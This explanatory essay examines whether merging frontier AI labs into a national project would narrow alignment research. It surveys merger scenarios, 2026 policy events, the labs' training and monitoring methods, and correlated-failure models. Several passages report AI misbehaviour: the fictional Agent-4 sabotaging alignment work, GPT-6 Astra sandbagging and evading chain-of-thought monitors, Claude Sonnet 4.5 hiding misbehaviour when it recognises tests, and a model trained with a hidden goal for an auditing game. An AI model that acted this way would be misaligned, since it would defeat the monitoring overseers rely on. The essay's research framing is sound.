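# Would merging the frontier AI labs into one national project reduce the variety of alignment research?

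## What would be merged, and what might be lost?

A merged national AI project is a hypothetical program in which one government-backed organization takes over the staff, computing power and models of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These labs, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each lab employs its own safety researchers, who have their own ideas about how to make a powerful system do what people intend. A merger could end their disagreements, either by settling them or by funding only one side.

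No such merger had happened by early December 2026. Forecasters have predicted one, however, and a US senator has wondered aloud about one.

### How developers make a model, and where alignment comes in

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network accurately predicts text from roughly the whole public internet. The model can then imitate almost any author but has no settled character. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on instructions and good responses so that it behaves as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favor whatever earned high scores.

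Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most of the difficulty comes from the times when nobody is checking. A model can earn a high score for honesty by making true statements or by making false statements that the grader cannot tell from true ones. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of AI over the next few years, points out that a company can train a model on written rules but cannot check whether the training worked. It can observe only that the model seems to have followed the rules so far. A mismatch may stay hidden until a system gains more autonomy or capability, as Fortune (2026) noted in a report on lab researchers' worries.

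Nobody can yet verify directly that an alignment method works, so researchers are trying different ones. Some try to read a model's internal workings, some use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and some train models to follow a written statement of principles. The portfolio of approaches is the set of alignment methods under development at one time, by any developer. A line of research is an independent bet if its success or failure does not depend on the people, models and assumptions behind another line. So two teams with different methods may be less independent than they look, for instance if both test their ideas on the same model lineage. A model lineage is a family of models descended from the same base model, data and training methods.

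### Three forms of merger

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one project with having several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. By centralizing, they mean either merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. In a merger, a government could either combine the labs' teams into a single staff or keep the teams separate under one authority. These three forms of centralization would affect alignment research very differently.

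Suppose three labs each pursue a different alignment method on their own models. If the government closes two of them and gives their chips to the third, two lines of work stop. The surviving lab might choose to hire the researchers and restart their work, but it might not keep the models they had studied.

If the government instead absorbs all three teams into one staff, it keeps the people and their knowledge. But they would all work on one model lineage, share one budget and answer to one head of research, who may see little value in what two of the teams were doing.

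Separate teams under one authority could keep their own managers, models and shares of computing power, so the mix of alignment research might at first be unchanged by a merger. But one office could then end any of the three lines of research, or all but one of them, whereas before the merger each of the three companies decided whether to end its own.

Hadshar and Davidson sketch a mixed design in which a central project does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares models close to the state of the art with private companies that fine-tune them and sell access. They offer it as a way to limit the project's power. Alignment research on fine-tuning would still be spread across several teams, but they would all depend on the same pretrained base.

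### The scenarios

*AI 2027* gives the most detailed picture of a merger. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers gather evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned and sabotaging alignment work. A whistleblower leaks their memo, the government installs a joint Oversight Committee, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

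In October, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise and, according to AI 2027, reduces groupthink. The enlarged team can explore dozens of research agendas in parallel and argues hard about them. Most of the resources then go to one agenda, under which the AI systems must reason in readable English and are not trained to make that reasoning look nice. The new model, Safer-1, is easier to monitor but weaker. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

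That loss of speed endangers OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival, and the merger in November is meant to protect it. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the executive powers to compel private companies, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The rival chief executives accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the project, and the Oversight Committee grows to between five and ten technology executives and as many officials. Hundreds more alignment researchers join, and by January 2028 they have used Safer-1 as a testbed to produce an aligned successor.

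The story therefore includes both a merger of the first kind, closure, and a large and varied alignment effort. But the variety comes before the merger, when one company brings in outsiders. The merger adds computing power and time, and all the later work uses a single model lineage. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from that starting point, and they state that it is not a recommendation. It describes coherently how a merged project could run many agendas at once, but it isn't evidence that one would. In the same scenario, China merges its labs by absorption. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective around one company and pool their algorithmic insights, data and chips.

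Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an American merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps in a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, with a relationship to the Defense Department like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He considers outright nationalization possible but not necessary. He expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and the project to be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. A single core team suggests that the labs would be absorbed into it, but a joint venture could also keep separate teams, and he does not specify those details.

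Aschenbrenner's case for the project is mainly about national security, but he also argues that competition could push every lab to rush through the period when AI systems begin to automate AI research, and that at least some labs would neglect safety. Western developers may want to use part of their lead over China to solve safety problems, which they can do only if they coordinate. He doubts that regulation could keep up with events that change weekly. He also concedes that he is not confident a government project would be competent, and he presents the merger more as a prediction than a proposal.

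Security also dominates the other calls for a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that recommendation and then examines the extreme case, a single project under direct government control. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia made the same comparison while he chaired the Senate intelligence committee. He asked whether national security might call for merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon, and said that the country had not had "three Manhattan Projects, we had one". His emphasis seems to have changed by July 2026, when his office's *On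 the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026) listed "promoting competition and safety" among four legislative priorities. For people who reason mainly about security, the effect on any particular alignment method is secondary, so a planner concerned with spies could narrow the research without intending to.

### The worry and the hope

A merger could leave alignment research dependent on a single method. Nobody knows which alignment method will work in systems much more capable than today's, or whether any will. While several labs work separately, a flaw in one lab's approach need not affect another's, and researchers elsewhere may notice the flaw because they started from different assumptions. A merged project with one leadership, one flagship model and a deadline would have reasons to pick one method and move everyone onto it. If that method failed, the researchers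 who understood the alternatives might have spent years on other work, and the models they had used to develop those alternatives might no longer exist.

A merger might instead allow alignment researchers to pursue more methods than the separate labs support now, as the enlarged team does in *AI 2027*. Rival labs duplicate each other's work, keep some findings secret and fear that time spent on safety will put them behind a competitor. A single project could pool the findings, give promising but neglected ideas enough computing power for a real test, and slow down when the evidence looked bad. If the labs' methods are already much alike, there is also less variety to lose than people worried about a merger assume.

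### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", but they are so uncertain that their firmest advice is for anyone sure it would be good: "you shouldn't be." They base their analysis on three factors: racing, concentration of power and information security.

They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can race each other and regulation can slow a race between several. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead, but China might centralize in response, and bureaucracy or reduced innovation might slow the merged project down. They are also unsure about the effect on security, because one project's weights would be harder to steal but also more valuable to a thief. They see the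 concentration of power as the most serious drawback. A single project would face no Western competitor, have less reason to share its best systems with the public and be closer to the government. Checks written into its charter would be policy choices, and so easier to reverse than competition. They add that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects.

The three factors do not include variety of alignment methods, though some of the arguments are related to it. Competing labs have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A single project also leaves fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose malpractice. These arguments concern how hard the labs try and who catches their mistakes. Labs could compete fiercely on safety while all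 using the same method, and that method could still fail.

The more likely a reader thinks misalignment is, the more this omission matters. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimate, and they do not expect centralizing to reduce the risk of AI takeover significantly. Their verdict could be strengthened if merging narrows the search for a solution to misalignment, or weakened if it lets more methods get a serious trial.

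### Where things stand in December 2026

The federal government has become more involved with the labs during 2026 but has not merged them. In the sharpest episode, a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of the company's systems, including for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, the law used to merge the labs in *AI 2027*. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* reports that Fortune's AI editor described this threat as a kind of "soft nationalization". Invoking the act would have forced the government's terms on Anthropic but not on its rivals.

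In March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". By Cassel's account, he may not have thought this likely, and he called instead for a close partnership between governments and the companies. In June President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted that Altman had suggested OpenAI could cede shares voluntarily. If the government owned part of all three companies, it would have a say in each one's research program, but there would still be three programs.

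Opinion is split on going further. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control in any form, while Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their systems can do, internal teams to run those controls, and outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to a summary by the Czech outlet iDNES.cz (2026). Trump then announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force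 adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). This started a 120-day window, ending February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The labs' leaders have since asked for further constraints. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligent systems may become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact on human control. *AI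 leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, collects these proposals. All of them would constrain the companies but keep them as separate developers.

The task force met the signatories again on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at the meeting. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to set minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31. The controls are to include alignment monitoring, which each company will still do on its own models with its own staff.

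## How different are the labs' alignment methods today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all train their models through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their alignment methods either add something to one of these stages or examine the model afterwards, so the labs can differ in their training signals and in how they check whether the training worked.

### Ways to train a model

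The oldest method in wide use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two answers from the model to the same request and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

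P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. The developers then have the main model answer new requests and adjust its weights to raise its scores. They usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, because otherwise it can learn to produce strange text that scores well.

Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that RLHF has become a default ingredient in training because it makes a model more useful as well as better behaved, and because it is easy to add to other training. They also note that it assumes that raters can recognize good work and that the reward model captures what the raters prefer.

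Constitutional training replaces many of the human choices with AI feedback guided by written principles. In the version Anthropic published in 2022, the model first criticized and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and the developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. An evaluator model then compared pairs of new answers against the principles, and its choices replaced the human choices in RLHF. The evaluator and the model in training can start from the same network, according to Dung and Mai. People still write the principles but no longer judge every answer, so developers can cover many more cases, but they have to trust the evaluator to apply the principles as intended.

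OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason over a written specification. Developers give a reasoning model a request along with the relevant rules, and collect the reasoning and answers it produces. A grader model, also given the rules, selects the best examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the grader scores the model's answers against the rules. Constitutional training originally used the written text mainly to grade answers, while deliberative alignment also teaches the model to work through the text before it answers.

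All three methods need a person or a model that can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is for cases where people cannot do this unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be unable to check a thousand-step proof, but the opposing system only has to point to one faulty step. Debate works only if truth is easier to defend than falsehood. Dung and Mai note that researchers have proved, under idealized assumptions, that some debate protocols favor the truth even when one debater is much stronger than the other.

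Two other forms of scalable oversight use weaker systems to train stronger ones. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for several AI assistants. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole team, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak supervisor labels the training examples for a stronger model. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn what the supervisor was trying to teach and do the task better than the supervisor. Dung and Mai report that this happened in 2023 experiments on some tasks but not all.

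### Ways to check a model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes each word. They can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish the activations for requests they have labeled harmful from those for requests they have labeled harmless. They can also steer the model by recording its activations on two contrasting prompts, subtracting one set from the other, and adding or removing the difference while the model runs. If removing the difference changes the model's behavior in the way they predicted, they have some evidence about what the difference represents.

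Reading what the model writes is much simpler. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads those steps and alerts someone if they contain a plan to cheat or deceive. Monitoring doesn't require a theory of the network's internals, but it works only while the model does its important reasoning in text that people or other models can follow. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

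### What each lab relies on

Anthropic has built much of its training around its constitution. In January 2026 it published a new version, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes as a move away from a simple list of rules. The new version relies more on principles and reasons but keeps some absolute prohibitions. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, gives a ban on helping with biological weapons as an example.

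Anthropic uses a constitution at several stages of training its Claude models, according to *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Claude uses it to generate training material for later versions, including texts that help a model learn the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, suitable responses, and rankings of possible responses. The constitution itself, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialized models do not fully fit it.

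Anthropic also makes unusual use of interpretability in its checks before release. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experiments with three interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. The methods were sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic and DeepMind disagree about (see below); attribution graphs, which trace the internal steps that led to an output; and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

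OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, which it describes as a public framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, calls alignment training the "primary lever" against misaligned behavior. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the makeup of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It treats monitoring as an additional safeguard and now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model uses tools.

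The same document reports a problem with that layer. Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI counts this as a sign of better alignment, and it may be one, but if the monitors in that simulation relied on the chain of thought, part of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought, which would bring it closer to Anthropic's practice.

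Google DeepMind set out its plan in a 2025 paper on technical AGI safety by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is training, including scalable oversight, which DeepMind calls amplified oversight. The second is monitoring the system and restricting what it can access, which should limit the harm if the training fails. Interpretability supports both. Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, described a similar approach to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. He said he wanted "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence, and that he was a convert to probes, a boring technique that works.

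The alignment methods of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind overlap a great deal. All three train their models on feedback, monitor them and study their internals. Anthropic puts more weight on its constitution and on examining activations, OpenAI on its specification and on reading the chain of thought, and DeepMind on scalable oversight and on combining several layers of defense. Dung and Mai point out that OpenAI also lists several layers of defense among its core safety principles. Meta and xAI have published much less about alignment than these three, and neither has a distinctive method that would obviously disappear in a merger.

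### A count of the papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) measured the spread of safety research topics for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They searched a large preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind for safety papers from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the topic that fitted it best.

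| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (includes constitutional training and debate) | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | 1% |
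| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers, and the top four topics account for 69, so the labs' combined research was already concentrated on a few topics without a merger. Delaney and colleagues attribute part of this to incentives. RLHF improves chatbots that companies can sell now, while debate was too immature in 2024 to help any deployed system, so the researchers expected companies to favor methods closer to RLHF. They also expected work on deliberately misaligned test models, interacting systems and safety by design to stay slow unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported it.

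The labs differed in how much interpretability research they published. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 papers, although their own table lists 19 on the topic. They suggest that the company's history and values may explain its lead better than commercial incentives do. The lead is probably smaller than it looks. When Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared the count on an online forum, DeepMind's Arthur Conmy replied that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output for the period. The count also leaves out unpublished research, and companies have reasons to keep some safety work private.

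The survey by Delaney and colleagues is already dated in other ways. It found no papers on controlling systems that might be misaligned, but by 2026 OpenAI was running monitors for this purpose across its tool-using models. It also had no separate category for reading a model's chain of thought, which has since become one of OpenAI's main safeguards. The topics labs work on can evidently change a good deal in two years without a merger.

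### Sparse autoencoders: one tool, two verdicts

Counting topics cannot show whether two teams working on the same topic would reach the same conclusions. DeepMind and Anthropic provided an unplanned test of this when both worked on sparse autoencoders.

The tool addresses a basic difficulty in reading activations. Single numbers in a network usually respond to many unrelated concepts at once, so examining them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from z. In one common version, described by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, training minimizes

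‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilding. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so it pushes most of them to zero, and the number λ sets how hard it pushes. The idea behind the method is that any one piece of text involves only a few of the many concepts a model knows. If training goes well, each entry in z, called a feature, responds to a single concept. Researchers find out which one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and, by turning it up, made a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response.

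Anthropic published its first major result with sparse autoencoders in October 2023, and other labs soon took up the method. Within about six months, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals, in a progress update that it said was inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's improvements to the method. OpenAI researchers scaled up their own version that year.

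In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the tool helped with a practical problem, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, an openly available Google model. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 that differed from the training set. Some of the test requests used unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a detector built on a few clear concepts to handle unfamiliar cases better than a probe that used all the activations.

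The results went the other way. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the task needed.

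Smith and colleagues did find one use for the autoencoders, which was to spot accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They corrected these differences before the main comparison. They conceded that this put the autoencoders at a slight disadvantage, because a linear probe trained on the uncorrected data might have relied on the brackets.

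DeepMind's team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. It based this decision partly on this experiment and partly on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda (2025), which had found that simple alternatives could match the autoencoders on several jobs where they had looked promising. According to Peng and colleagues, the study compared the methods on 113 classification tasks, varying the amount and quality of the data, and found no setting in which the autoencoders did better.

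Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better detector. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on few concepts, not whether the autoencoder had found the right ones. He also thought that when a simple method wins, researchers should often lower their opinion of interpretability in general, not just of this tool. The DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a tool that does it much worse than a probe has a real weakness. They added that the tool had had few successes elsewhere, and that they disagreed among themselves about how much weight the experiment deserved.

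Marks was thinking of a different kind of task, in which investigators don't know what they are looking for. In an auditing game that he and his colleagues ran, some researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. A linear probe needs labeled examples of the concept it is meant to detect, and an investigator who doesn't know the goal can't supply them. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. But Marks conceded that the evidence for sparse autoencoders was weaker than it had first seemed, because a simple search through the training data had also done well in the game.

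Peng and colleagues later observed that the negative results came from tasks in which researchers name a concept beforehand and use a method to detect or produce it, while the positive results came from tasks in which they want to learn which concepts are present. The Google DeepMind team takes much the same view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It still regards autoencoders as powerful for discovery, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. It is less clear whether autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial setting where those features were known.

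Anthropic has kept using autoencoders for discovery. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods applied to Claude Mythos Preview, describes one trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass", which auditors could use to see what the model was representing when it misbehaved.

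Anthropic's results also supported part of DeepMind's case. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behavior appeared to have dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for this awareness, misbehavior reappeared in about 8% of cases. According to DeepMind's account, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this work to argue that interpretability teams should start with simple methods and judge their progress on concrete tasks.

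The two labs had started from the same idea, not from independent inventions, but each could decide for itself whether to continue. If DeepMind's leaders had also been running Anthropic's program in 2025, they might have scaled down the auditing work along with the rest, or Marks might have persuaded them to keep it. Instead, DeepMind moved its people to other problems, Anthropic continued, and their public argument gave other researchers a clearer idea of what the tool is for.

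### How deep the differences go

There is a good case that the labs' alignment methods differ only superficially. The leading models are all transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and the labs train them on similar text in a similar order. Dung and Mai note that RLHF, constitutional training, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability fit easily into this standard process. Most of these methods assume that a model learns its abilities in pretraining and that alignment training then brings out the right ones. If that assumption fails in more capable systems, it could fail at every lab. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many alignment methods share weaknesses of this kind.

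Debate and iterated distillation and amplification differ more, because they give a model its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, differs further still, because it would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Dung and Mai treat it as an example of safety by design, a topic on which the companies had published almost nothing by 2024. Some of the most independent approaches may therefore lie outside the labs, where a merger would affect them only indirectly, for instance by drawing away the researchers or computing power they need.

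The labs also share people. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the modern form of RLHF. One of them, Jan Leike, later moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Another, Dario Amodei, was also one of the three OpenAI researchers who proposed debate in 2018. He later co-founded Anthropic, while his co-author Geoffrey Irving went to DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a shared research agenda, has authors from Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities and nonprofits. According to a footnote, one contributor did the work before joining Anthropic. Researchers who move bring their methods and assumptions with them, so the three labs are likely to be pursuing fewer than three independent approaches.

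Two labs that use the same basic design can still produce models that misbehave in different ways, because they train them with different data, written principles and graders. The labs also differ in their standards of evidence, as the autoencoder dispute showed. A merged project could remove these differences fairly quickly by adopting one model and one set of principles. It would remove much less variety in basic design, because the labs' designs already differ little.

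That may be starting to change. OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. AI safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping the chain of thought readable. Such a standard would make the labs more alike in one respect, to protect a safety check that any of them can use.

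## How much do several methods help if they can fail together?

Engineers who build dangerous things rarely depend on a single protection. At a nuclear plant, they make normal operation as reliable as they can, then add monitoring systems and emergency plans in case it fails. They call this defense in depth and often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a protection, each hole is a condition under which it fails, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai argue that alignment needs the same approach because no single method is reliable enough to rule out a catastrophe.

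They illustrate the benefit with arithmetic. Suppose safety depends on one method that fails one time in a hundred, and we replace it with ten methods that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, and one working method is enough to prevent disaster, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. But if the ten methods always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still one in ten, which is ten times the failure rate of the single method they replaced.

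### A model with one shared cause

Real alignment methods presumably lie between these extremes. A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates what happens there. Suppose some condition would defeat every method under development. For instance, advanced models might learn early in training to fake good behavior. The condition holds with probability c. If it does not hold, each of n methods fails independently with probability q. The chance that they all fail is

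P(all n fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Suppose c is 0.3 and each method alone has a 0.5 chance of failing. The formula must then give 0.5 when n is 1, so q is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. The table gives the chance of joint failure for this case and for three other values of c, with each method's own chance of failing kept at 0.5.

| Chance of the shared condition (c) | 1 method | 2 methods | 4 methods | 10 methods |
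|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When c is 0.3, a second method lowers the chance of joint failure from 0.50 to 0.36. Adding more methods can't lower it below 0.30, because it is never less than c. When c is zero, each added method halves the chance of joint failure.

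Adding a method that the shared condition does not affect can lower the chance of joint failure below the floor. Suppose researchers already have four methods with c at 0.3. A fifth of the same kind would leave the chance of joint failure at about 0.30. A fifth that is unaffected by the shared condition but fails 80% of the time for unrelated reasons would lower it to 0.24. So an unreliable method can be the best one to add. Dung and Mai, who do not use this model, similarly think researchers should often prefer a method with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

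Nobody knows what c is for alignment methods, and comparing the methods two at a time wouldn't reveal it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the same formula to language models answering the same question and shows that correlations between pairs do not determine how often three or more models all fail. In the example with c at 0.3, any two methods fail together with probability 0.36, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. Three methods with these pairwise figures could all fail with any probability between 0.21 and 0.36.

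### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently. A computer could then run all the versions and use the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures were independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students, who were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, produced 27 programs that passed an acceptance test. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random cases and checked the results against a program they trusted.

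Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. The students had worked separately, but when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Some parts of alignment may well be hard for everyone too, in which case several labs working separately could still get the same parts wrong.

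*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, underlying model and programming language, with models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

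The extra versions still helped a lot. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. So using several methods can be worthwhile even if they are far from independent, provided they don't share all their failures.

### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai tried to work out which alignment methods would fail together. They chose seven methods and considered how each would fare under seven conditions:

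- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a method imposes. A rule against building anything beyond 2010-level AI would be safe, for example, but many developers would ignore it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
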